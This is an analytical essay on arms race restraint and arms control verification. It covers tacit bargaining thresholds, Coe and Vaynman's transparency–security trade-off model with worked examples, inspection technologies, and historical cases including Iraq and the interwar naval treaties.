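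The choice of threshold for responding matters a great deal. Suppose two rivals each limit themselves to 10 new missiles a year, and each estimates the other's output with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 missiles. The table compares how three thresholds perform when the rival keeps to 10 and when it cheats by building 16.

| Respond if the estimate exceeds | False alarm in a given year | At least one false alarm in five years | Chance of catching a cheat in a given year |
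| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 (too strict) | 37% | 90% | 95% |
| 15 | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 22 (too lax) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% |

The strict threshold catches nearly all cheating, but false alarms will probably restart the race within five years even if nobody cheats. Under the lax threshold, a rival that cheats has an 89% chance of going five years without a response, which would give it 30 extra missiles. Only the middle threshold could hold for long and still discourage cheating, though it would also produce some false alarms and miss some cheating.

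Even a good threshold will produce alarms that are hard to interpret. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to show that a system can be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms even if its evidence is more ambiguous. Deterrence can itself make alarms more ambiguous. With a threshold of 15, 59% of alarms are genuine if one rival in ten cheats, but only 21% are if fear of getting caught reduces that to one in fifty.

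The size of the response matters as well. Suppose B builds 10 missiles but A estimates 16. If each side exactly matches what it last saw, A builds 16 the next year, B builds 16 the year after, and they continue to take turns building 16 indefinitely. If A instead adds only half the apparent excess, it builds 13. That is below B's threshold of 15 for responding, so B still builds 10, and A returns to 10 a year later.

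Downs and Rocke used computer simulations to find out when a state should make the first cut. In some runs the rival matched the state's last move, in others it kept building whatever the state did, and in others it was cautious and answered a cut with a smaller one. If both sides have been adding 6 units a year and one drops to 2, the cautious rival drops to 4. The best strategy depended on how likely each type of rival was, which the state making the cut doesn't know.

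Bias makes this harder, because people tend to give their own efforts too much weight and rivals tend to put the worst interpretation on each other's behaviour. Suppose each side notices only half of any cut the other makes. A cuts by 4, B sees a cut of 2 and matches it, and A sees a cut of 1. The cuts soon shrink to nothing, although both sides thought they were reciprocating. Downs and Rocke included some bias in their simulations and judged that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

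Fear can also prevent restraint that nearly everyone wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that would each prefer that neither acquire new weapons, but would want the weapons if the other were going to get them. Each state also has a small chance of being hostile, meaning that it will arm whatever the other does. A nervous state arms in case its rival is hostile, a calmer one arms because its rival may be nervous, and under some conditions this continues until both are certain to arm. If hostile states are rare enough, talks can make a race very unlikely, even though what the two sides say is unenforceable. This is a good reason to combine tacit bargaining with public announcements.

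### The races in the 1985 study

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, their 1985 study of races that did not end in war, Downs, Rocke and Randolph Siverson found that success in slowing a race depended on what each side wanted from it and on problems of recognition and control. Recognition means telling whether the rival has cooperated. Control means getting one's own armed forces and arms manufacturers to carry out the response, which is difficult when the response involves cancelling a weapon.

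Even the direction of a rival's response can be uncertain. In one of their examples, a state builds defences that make each enemy weapon 10% less effective, so the enemy must pay about 10% more for the same military effect. If the enemy settles for 10% less effect, it buys as many weapons as before. If it settles for only 5% less, it buys more weapons, so defences meant to make the race less dangerous end up enlarging it.

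The study took its races mainly from Huntington's list. The table gives Huntington's dates for the eight races without a war and adds how each one ended.

| Race | How it ended |
| --- | --- |
| Britain and France, 1840–1866 | No arms agreement |
| France and Germany, 1874–1894 | No arms agreement |
| Britain against France and Russia, 1884–1904 | A colonial settlement with France, but no naval limits |
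| Argentina and Chile, 1890–1902 | Written naval limits in 1902 |
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1912 | Informal restraint, according to Maurer |
| Britain and the United States, 1916–1930 | Naval treaties in 1922 and 1930 |
| Japan and the United States, 1916–1922 | Naval treaty in 1922 |
| United States and Soviet Union, from 1946 | Still under way in 1985, with several agreements |

Three of the eight races ended in written limits, or four if informal restraint counts. With so few cases, the Wilson interval for three in eight runs from 14% to 69%. The share for all races is probably lower than three in eight, because the list leaves out every race that ended in war.

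The race between Britain and France shows why the other endings are hard to classify. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares a nineteenth-century naval race between them with the nuclear race between the superpowers. It finds that the naval race involved no arms diplomacy, and attributes this to the rivalry having little connection with the rest of Anglo-French diplomacy. If neither government proposed limits, the end of the race is weak evidence of restraint. After 1866, France was more worried about Prussia.

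### A test moratorium, a set of nuclear cuts and a failed naval offer

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. The United States and Britain went ahead with their planned tests. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year if the Soviet Union also held off. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer.

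The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November, after the talks had opened. A strict rule of responding to every violation would have ended the moratorium in its first week. Eisenhower said that the United States no longer had to keep its promise but would hold off testing for now, and the Soviet tests stopped. No country openly broke the moratorium for almost three years, even after Eisenhower let the formal American pledge lapse at the end of 1959. American weapons scientists did secretly run experiments with nuclear yields smaller than that of a pound of TNT, which Eisenhower's government did not regard as weapons tests.

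The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet series was large and included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The series must have taken months to prepare, so the work had probably begun while the moratorium still held. The moratorium stopped tests for 34 months, but the other side therefore had little warning of its end. In 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

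The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went further, because they removed weapons that both sides already had. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and eliminate its entire worldwide stock of nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a similar list of cuts, and Boris Yeltsin announced further Russian cuts in January 1992.

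The reply came eight days after the first announcement, while the talks that led to START I had lasted nine years. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons. Bush declared the American withdrawals complete in July 1992, and by then Russia had brought home the short-range nuclear weapons stationed in other former Soviet republics.

The weakness of the initiatives was that neither side could inspect the other. The United States has since accused Russia of keeping some of the weapons it promised to eliminate, while Russia says its pledges were political, not legally binding. The initiatives produced large cuts, but nobody outside the Russian government can say how fully Russia kept its pledges.

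An earlier British attempt failed. In 1906, Britain's Liberal government cut that year's programme of large warships from four to three. It planned to start only two the next year, with a third to be added unless the coming peace conference at The Hague agreed on limits. Germany refused to discuss limits at the conference in 1907, and Britain ordered the third ship. In 1908, Germany passed a law raising its rate to four large ships a year, and in 1909 Britain decided to build eight.

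Historians can reasonably disagree about whether this was a serious attempt at restraint. Britain already had the first of the new battleships, and many Germans saw the offer as a way to lock in Britain's lead. The Liberals also wanted money for social reforms, which may be why they made the first cut.

### Telling restraint from other reasons not to build

A state might forgo a weapon because it hopes its rival will do the same, because it doesn't want the weapon, or because it can't afford it. These cases look the same in a list of the weapons each state has built.

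Oye relays advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner. When rivals appear to cooperate, researchers should first ask whether either had any reason not to, and when rivals race, whether both preferred racing. If neither had a reason to defect, or if both preferred to race, the case is not evidence about how well tacit bargaining works, because the rivals had no temptation to overcome or nothing to agree on.

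Treaties raise the same problem. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states may comply with most agreements because those agreements require little change. They proposed measuring an agreement's depth, or how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Researchers could apply that test to unwritten restraint, though it is harder without a text that lists what each side was meant to give up.

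The American missile force in the 1960s shows why tacit restraint is hard to identify. The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967, and the Soviet Union went on to build about 1,600. The United States had probably stopped because it had enough. American officials had concluded that more missiles would add little, and the country was developing a model with several warheads, which later made up about half the force. The halt could be counted as a failed attempt at tacit restraint, but if the United States stopped because it had enough, the Soviet Union did not turn down an offer.

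Sceptics doubt that rivals respond to each other much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, disputes the "action-reaction" narrative, which blames American weapons programmes for setting off arms races. If rivals build mainly according to their own plans, American restraint is unlikely to slow them. The missile numbers after 1967 fit that view. Gorbachev's reply in 1991 fits it less easily, although by then the Soviet Union was short of money and had its own reasons to worry about keeping thousands of small nuclear weapons safe.

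Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | If the state was holding back | If it didn't want the weapon | If it lacked the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it announced | A condition that its rival could meet | No condition, or one it later ignored | Possibly a condition, to make a virtue of necessity |
| What it did when the rival built | Resumed soon afterwards | Still did not build | Tried to build, but slowly or not at all |
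| Its other military spending | Enough to pay for the weapon | Enough to pay for the weapon | Cuts in many programmes |
| Its internal records | Officials expected the rival to respond | Officials saw little use for the weapon | Officials discussed the cost |

An announced condition is most useful when it sets a deadline and describes steps that outsiders can see. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothballing half its bombers. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the United States would make the cut permanent. The United States never tried this, but a Soviet cut by the deadline would have been hard to explain as coincidence.

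Evidence from a single case can point to different motives. Britain attached no condition to its first cut in 1906, so it may have made that cut simply to save money. But it attached a condition to the third ship of the next programme, and ordered the ship when Germany did not meet it. The delay to that ship is therefore better evidence of tacit bargaining than the larger programme is.

The American side of the test moratorium also looks like restraint, since the United States wanted more tests, could afford them and resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union did. The initiatives of 1991 are a less clear case. The two sides' steps matched closely and came within days of each other, but the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany once Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe. Bush might have withdrawn those shells even if Moscow had done nothing in return.

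Internal records can settle some of these questions, but only some governments open their archives. A dataset that required such records would contain many American and British cases and few Chinese ones. It would be better to grade each case by the strength of its evidence, so that users could see how the total changes when they drop the weaker cases.

### How unwritten cases change the rate

If the success rate is measured per arms race, counting tacit restraint as a success can only raise it. In an invented example, five of 71 races end in written agreements, a rate of 7%. If historians found that four other races had ended in tacit restraint, the rate would rise to nine in 71, or 13%. Failed attempts at tacit restraint would not change the rate, because those races already count as failures.

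If the denominator is attempts, adding tacit ones raises the overall success rate only if they succeed more often than formal ones. On Kreps's list, 29 of 48 proposed agreements took effect, or 60%. If researchers added 12 successful cases of tacit restraint, the rate would rise to 41 in 60, or 68%. If they then added 30 failed tacit attempts, it would fall to 41 in 90, or 46%.

Failed tacit attempts are even harder to find than failed negotiations, because a state that quietly delays a missile, gets no response and then builds it leaves little evidence outside its own files. The 68% figure would therefore be easy to reach, but it would probably be too high.

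A list of arms races also leaves out cases where restraint kept a race from starting. Vaynman's theory suggests that such cases could be common. Vaynman argues that states that already expect each other to cooperate can hold back informally and avoid the work of monitoring. When they become less sure of each other, they turn to a written agreement, usually one with light reporting requirements as a hedge. States that are confident their rival would cheat don't sign an agreement at all.

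A new treaty can therefore be a sign of growing doubt. Suppose two states hold back informally for ten years, become uneasy and then sign an agreement. A dataset of written agreements would record ten years without arms control followed by a success, even though neither state had changed how much it was arming.

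## Why monitoring can make an agreement impossible

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of the transparency–security trade-off, the risk that inspectors will also learn a state's other military secrets. They use a model to show when that risk prevents an agreement that would benefit both states.

### How the model works

Two states, A and B, share a set of disputed issues worth 1 in each period. B can arm, and A can monitor B. Every period runs in the same order:

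1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the disputed issues.
2. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring.
3. B accepts the offer or rejects it. A rejection also ends the game in conflict.
4. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
5. If the investment succeeds, A learns of it at once. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τc if B is closed, or with a higher probability τo if B is open.

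A's costly action could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, a covert attempt to overthrow B's government, or an arms build-up of its own. The model treats these alike because they all preserve A's power relative to B's, so "conflict" here covers arms races as well as wars. When B is closed, A has only unilateral monitoring, such as spies, satellites and intercepted messages. When B is open, A also has cooperative monitoring, such as inspections or reports from B.

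W_n^A and W_n^B are the values that A and B expect from conflict if B is newly armed. If B is not newly armed, the subscript is c when B is closed and o when it is open. New arms raise B's value and lower A's. Openness can raise A's value or lower B's, but never the reverse. Conflict always destroys something, so the two values add up to less than the total at stake, which is 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.

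Coe and Vaynman consider only cases in which B would find arming worthwhile if there were no deal. Without a deal, B stays closed and keeps investing, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. B stays closed because openness would improve A's prospects in a conflict, and A would then offer B less. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that B has no reason to hide the fact that it is arming, because A already knows.

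### Deals without inspectors

In a closed deal, B agrees not to arm, A offers B a larger share in return, and A relies on unilateral monitoring. If A catches B arming, both go back to the outcome without a deal. Such a deal can exist only if:

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

V_p^A and V_p^B are what A and B can expect once the deal has broken down. The surplus, S = 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B, is what the two states save by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict. A can offer B at most the whole surplus as a reward, because A would be better off without a deal if it offered more.

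The expression in square brackets on the left is the chance that B loses its reward in a period when it cheats. B loses the reward if the investment succeeds and becomes visible (λ), or if the investment fails but A detects it (τc(1 − λ)). The whole left side is B's expected loss from cheating. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new arms over what B would get after punishment, minus the cost of investing.

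Suppose δ is 0.9, so the total at stake is 10, and λ and k are both 0.1. Conflict is worth 6 to A and 3 to B before B arms, and 3 to A and 6 to B afterwards. Without a deal, A tolerates B's attempts to arm and offers just enough to give B a total value of 3. Those repeated attempts have an expected cost of k/[1 − δ(1 − λ)], which is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. That leaves A with 6.47. The surplus from a deal is the 0.53 it would save.

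B's temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 3), or 0.17. If A's own intelligence detects cheating with probability 0.1, B's expected loss is only 0.9 × 0.19 × 0.53, or 0.09. Because this is less than the temptation, B would cheat, so no closed deal is possible. The expected loss would equal the temptation if the probability of detection were about 0.29.

Even then, A would often miss cheating. If B kept trying, it would have a 28% chance of arming before A caught it, compared with 53% when the probability of detection is 0.1. The lower chance is low enough to deter B because B also values the deal it would lose.

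### Deals with inspectors

If A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B can open itself to inspection. An open deal must satisfy two conditions. One deters secret arming and has the same form as before:

δ[λ + τo(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

But if A would now do better in conflict than without a deal, it will punish cheating by starting a conflict while B is still exposed. V_p^A and V_p^B then equal W_o^A and W_o^B, which changes the surplus.

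The other condition keeps the deal safe from an open break by either side:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states share before either can profit from breaking the deal. A can then use what its inspectors have learned to start a conflict, which is worth δW_o^A today. B can expel the inspectors and invest in arms, which costs k and leads to W_n^B if the investment succeeds, or to V_c^B, B's value without a deal, if it fails. If these amounts add up to more than the total at stake, no division of the issues can keep both states in the deal.

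Coe and Vaynman define the transparency requirement as the minimum level of detection that deters B, and the security requirement as the maximum level that B can allow without tempting A to exploit what it learns. An open deal is possible only if the transparency requirement is no higher than the security requirement.

To continue the example, suppose B's value from conflict stays at 3 when B opens, while A's rises to 6 + s(τo − 0.1), where s measures how much military advantage A gains as monitoring improves.

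| s | A's conflict value when detection is 0.29 | Levels of detection that support a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.00 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 1 | 6.19 | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| 2 | 6.38 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| 5 | 6.94 | None |

When s is 5, B can safely allow detection of only about 0.26, but A needs 0.29. No deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one and some level of inspection would deter cheating.

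No deal is workable once s passes about 2.5. The security condition, which Coe and Vaynman use to define the maximum, still allows detection of up to 0.37 when s is 3. But as A's prospects in conflict improve, A demands more from the deal, leaving too little of the surplus to reward B for complying. The trade-off can therefore prevent a deal even when their maximum is above the minimum.

### Why fear of cheating is not enough

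The row where s is 0 shows what would happen if inspectors learned nothing except whether B was arming. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn that B was arming as soon as it would have without a deal and could respond just as quickly, so the deal would leave A no worse off militarily.

If new arms would give B nearly everything, making conflict worth 9 to B and nothing to A, the level of detection needed would rise only from 0.29 to 0.43. B's temptation to arm is much greater, but so is the surplus from a deal, because A would start a conflict at once without one.

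Earlier theories blamed arming on each side's inability to see what the other was doing. Coe and Vaynman attribute this secrecy to a deeper problem, which is that a state inspecting its rival cannot commit itself not to exploit what it sees. The rival therefore refuses to let it look closely enough to be sure of compliance.

Coe and Vaynman's argument depends on the assumption that periods are short, so that B can do little arming before A can react. If λ doubles to 0.2 in the original example and everything else stays the same, no deal works even with certain detection and no other secrets at risk, because B would accept one generous offer and take a one-in-five chance of arming before A could respond. The assumption is reasonable for warships that take years to build, but weaker for anything that a state could produce between two inspections. In those cases, fear of cheating might prevent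 an agreement even without the trade-off.

### What makes the trade-off mild or severe

The severity of the trade-off depends on how much access inspectors need and on what else they would learn.

Inspectors need more access if a weapon is small, if a state can make it quickly or at many sites, or if it looks like a civilian item. They also need more access when successful cheating would matter more. Coe and Vaynman note that a state with advanced nuclear skills needs closer monitoring under a ban on nuclear weapons than under a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons change the balance of power more when the state is supposed to have none.

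They compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a nuclear explosion, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large and few, and they work slowly. Turning the material into weapons is smaller and faster work that could happen at many military bases, and a state could pass off some of it as tests of conventional explosives. Inspectors would have to visit more places to enforce the second ban, and those places hold more military secrets.

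The monitored state's other secrets matter as much as the weapon itself. Inspectors will learn little that a rival could use if civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the armed forces. If the military owns the sites and also protects the government from its own people, inspectors may discover corruption, weak units or disloyal officers. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect open societies that are adversaries to reach agreements with each other more easily. Their theory also fits the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

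The same questions apply to AI data centres, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) classes AI companies' trained models and algorithms as highly sensitive information.

Governments can sometimes reduce the risk by preparing for inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that such preparation made secrecy concerns manageable in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Each also let the other's inspectors get close to missiles and warheads without revealing their secret designs. These examples come from agreements that states accepted, so they can't show how often the risk was too great for states to agree.

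In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both be open to inspection. Mutual inspections do not remove the danger, because either state can expel the other's inspectors and then attack using what its own inspectors have already learned. If the trade-off is too severe for even one of the states, they still cannot reach a deal in which both refrain from arming.

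### Third parties, better sensors and information barriers

One remedy is to have a third party inspect and report only whether a state is complying. In the example, this would bring s close to 0, and almost any level of detection above 0.29 would work. But A must trust the third party to report cheating, and B must trust it to keep everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival might place its own spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

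Better sensors could remove the need for inspectors. If satellites raised A's own detection rate from 0.1 to 0.29 in the example, a closed deal would become possible, and B's other secrets would no longer prevent an agreement. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose something between a closed and an open deal for the United States and Russia. Each country would open its missile silos as the other's satellites passed overhead, put unique markings on mobile launchers and bombers, and display the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads. A satellite could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, but counting the re-entry vehicles would still show the most warheads a missile could be carrying. The monitored state would choose what to uncover and when, so it would reveal less than to an inspector walking around the base.

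A satellite that can count missiles can also help to target them. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that this is why new technology does not always make arms control easier. She asks how a technology affects unilateral monitoring, whether a state can show that it controls the information it collects, and whether the technology makes concealment easier or harder.

To illustrate her point with the model, suppose better satellites also raise the value A gets from conflict with an unarmed B to 6.5 and lower B's to 2.5. B now has more to gain by arming, so the detection needed for a closed deal rises from 0.29 to 0.39. If the satellites raised detection to 0.35, they would meet the old requirement but not the new one.

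A different approach is to let inspectors measure something secret but see only part of the result, using a device called an information barrier. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to check that a warhead is genuine before a state dismantles it.

Their device sends neutrons through the object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons arrive at the detector later, so the full pattern of arrival times would reveal what the object contains. The device counts only the neutrons that arrive in two time windows agreed in advance, and shows the totals on a row of lights. Inspectors compare these with the totals for an object they already accept as genuine. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam so that inspectors can't work out the warhead's contents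 from the counts.

In a test, plates of highly enriched uranium stood in for a real warhead and depleted uranium stood in for a fake. The counts for the enriched plates matched each other, but the counts for the depleted uranium differed from them.

The monitored state may fear that an information barrier secretly records the full measurement, while the inspectors may fear that someone has rigged it to approve fakes. Kowitt and colleagues therefore built theirs from about 500 simple electronic parts instead of computer chips. Each part is large enough to X-ray or test, and only 15 carry the full signal. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet worked out how the two sides would certify the parts, or how to check the detector, cables and power supply. The device also addresses only one kind of leak, since inspectors must still travel to a sensitive site to use it.

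States may also refuse to hand over a list of their military sites at the start of negotiations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a method that commits a state to a complete list while keeping its entries secret. The state then reveals them in stages as inspections and diplomacy proceed. It doesn't have to reveal every site before it knows whether the talks will succeed, but if they do, its rival will eventually see the list.

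### How much depends on the assumptions

Coe and Vaynman assume that A may miss cheating but never falsely accuses B. They expect that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, though deals would become harder to sustain as the rate rose. Other inspection theorists often allow for both kinds of error, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains.

Adding false alarms greatly changes the results of the worked example. The table assumes that openness reveals no other secrets and that any alarm ends the deal for good.

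| Chance of a false alarm in each period | Detection needed for a deal |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 15% | 0.99 |

If the false-alarm rate is above about 15%, a deal is impossible even if A is certain to detect a violation. False alarms shorten the deal, which reduces the surplus, and they give B less reason to comply because B may be punished anyway. A then needs a higher level of detection, and therefore more access, which makes the trade-off worse. When s is 2, no deal can survive detection above 0.39, and a false-alarm rate of 5% would require more than that. Temporary punishments, like those in models of tacit restraint, would reduce the damage from false alarms.

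Detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence if the attackers are hard to identify. Baliga et al. (2020) found this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, which studied a state that cannot be sure who attacked it. Reducing false alarms, they found, strengthens deterrence.

The model also treats arming as all or nothing. Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if B could choose how much to arm. Small violations are harder to detect but also less tempting. If a violation a fifth as large had a fifth of the cost and a fifth of the benefit, a 7% chance of losing the deal in each period would be enough to deter it, compared with 36% for the full violation.

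That calculation assumes A would abandon the whole deal over a minor breach, which many governments would hesitate to do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges a similar simplification in a model of AI agreements, where any detected violation ends the agreement. In practice, a state might do something ambiguous, such as refuse a single inspection. A rival that tolerates each small breach could eventually face a large one.

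In the model, monitoring costs nothing. Coe and Vaynman justify this by arguing that inspections usually cost very little compared with arming or war. They accept that a high enough cost could prevent a deal but suspect this is rare. In the worked example, a deal would fail even if monitoring were certain to detect violations, if that monitoring cost more than about 0.034 per period, a third of what B would otherwise spend on arming.

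*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development and must pay for monitoring. The monitoring must be intensive enough to catch a cheater while the other country still has time to respond, but cheap enough that both prefer paying for it to racing. In Gan's example, a country with 12 months to respond needs monitoring that would detect cheating at an expected rate of about 0.032 times per month, and neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056. If monitoring costs twice as much, that limit falls to 0.028, below the required rate, and no agreement is possible. Agreement is also impossible at the original cost if the time to respond falls below about seven months. The payoffs are illustrative, and the model leaves out the military secrets that monitoring might reveal, so a real agreement could face obstacles from both cost and secrecy.

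The assumption that openness never helps B in a conflict is harder to judge. Coe and Vaynman argue that B would already have revealed any favourable information, with or without a deal. This is plausible for a display of strength, though a rival may not believe one that B has staged.

The model also assumes that both states know everything about each other's prospects except whether B has secretly invested. A therefore cannot overestimate B's existing forces and learn from an inspection that they are weaker than it feared. In practice, such a discovery could tempt A to attack, as the model implies, but it could also persuade A that it needs fewer weapons. If rivals often arm because they overestimate each other, inspections have a benefit that the model leaves out.

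## The evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. In each case, they asked whether governments at the time trusted their own intelligence to catch cheating. The theory predicts a closed deal if governments had that trust. If they did not, it predicts an open deal where the transparency–security trade-off is mild and no deal where it is severe.

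The table gives their assessment of seven attempts at arms control.

| Attempt | Was unilateral monitoring enough? | Security risk from inspections | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1990–2003 | No | Severe | No deal |
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | Inspections not needed | Closed deals |
| Armies and air forces between the wars | No | Severe | No deal |
| Missile and bomber freeze, 1964 | No | Severe | No deal |
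| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Inspections not needed | Closed deal |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–1983 | No | Severe | No deal |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Mild | Open deal |

All seven outcomes match the theory. That is weaker evidence if someone who didn't know the outcomes would have filled in the middle columns differently, or if other explanations fit the outcomes equally well.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

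After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States nevertheless invaded in 2003. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had disarmed, proved it and avoided the war.

American intelligence could not have enforced such a deal alone. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. When American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was so good at hiding things that a lack of evidence did not reassure them.

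Inspectors therefore needed wide access, but some of the places they most needed to see also kept Saddam safe. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and touring them would have shown how his guards operated. The Special Security Office concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used the inspections to contact coup plotters.

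The best evidence comes from captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They were talking in private, so they had little reason to invent an excuse. Also, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites.

However, these were also the best places to hide weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, not to hide weapons. That is plausible for the period after 1996, but in the early 1990s Iraq was still hiding a biological weapons programme, so it had both motives.

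The most common alternative explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing a study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. According to FBI notes of a 2004 conversation, Saddam did name Iran as the main reason he kept inspectors out, but he said he feared that inspectors would show Iran where Iraq was vulnerable. That is a version of the same trade-off with a different enemy, though a prisoner's account of his own motives is weak evidence either way.

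A more serious difficulty is that the United States may not have wanted the deal. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. If disarming would not end the sanctions, Iraq had little reason to accept inspectors, even if they could learn nothing except whether it had disarmed.

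Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the war would not have happened, but the months before the invasion make this doubtful. Under threat of attack, Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into presidential sites. The inspectors found no active weapons programmes, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. Coe and Vaynman could reply that four months of inspections were too few to reassure anyone, and that Iraq might have expelled the inspectors once the threat had passed. But their conclusion holds only if the American government would have accepted a favourable report, and there is little sign that it would have.

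They also cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, to show that sufficiently thorough inspections were possible. The group could question captured officials and search anywhere because the regime had fallen. A government still in power would probably not accept such inspections.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. In 1932 the British Admiralty wrote that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty expected them to notice a large one.

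Armies and air forces were harder to watch because a state could call up trained reservists or turn airliners into bombers. Inspections could have helped. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that it had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused.

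In British cabinet papers, the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

These documents are good evidence that secrecy influenced British policy, but they describe a different danger from the one in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the monitoring state uses what it learns to fight or out-arm the state it inspects. British ministers feared that France, a friendly country, would discover that Britain could not honour its promise under the 1925 Locarno Treaty to defend France against a German attack. Counting any awkward discovery as a security risk would make the theory much easier to confirm.

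Secrecy was only one obstacle to agreement on armies and aircraft. Better inspections would not have settled the disputes at the World Disarmament Conference over German equality and French security.

The naval treaties raise a different problem for Coe and Vaynman's claim that a closed deal will occur if, and only if, unilateral monitoring is good enough. Cruisers were nearly as easy to count as battleships, yet the Washington treaty did not limit how many each navy could have. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on the number and size of their cruisers. They reached a compromise in 1930, although cruisers had not become any easier to count.

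The Anglo-German race before 1914 also involved large ships built in known shipyards, but it produced no treaty. Being able to count a rival's ships is clearly not enough for a closed deal, though it may be necessary.

Coe and Vaynman tested one alternative explanation, that states agreed to limit offensive weapons and kept defensive ones. They found little support for it in official records. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and the conferences never produced an agreed definition.

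### Early Cold War evidence

A 1951 CIA estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, describes the trade-off almost exactly as they do. The CIA was assessing a plan for each superpower to declare its forces and let the other check the declaration. It wanted to make the Soviet Union disclose as much as possible while keeping the risk to the United States low, and judged these aims "largely contradictory".

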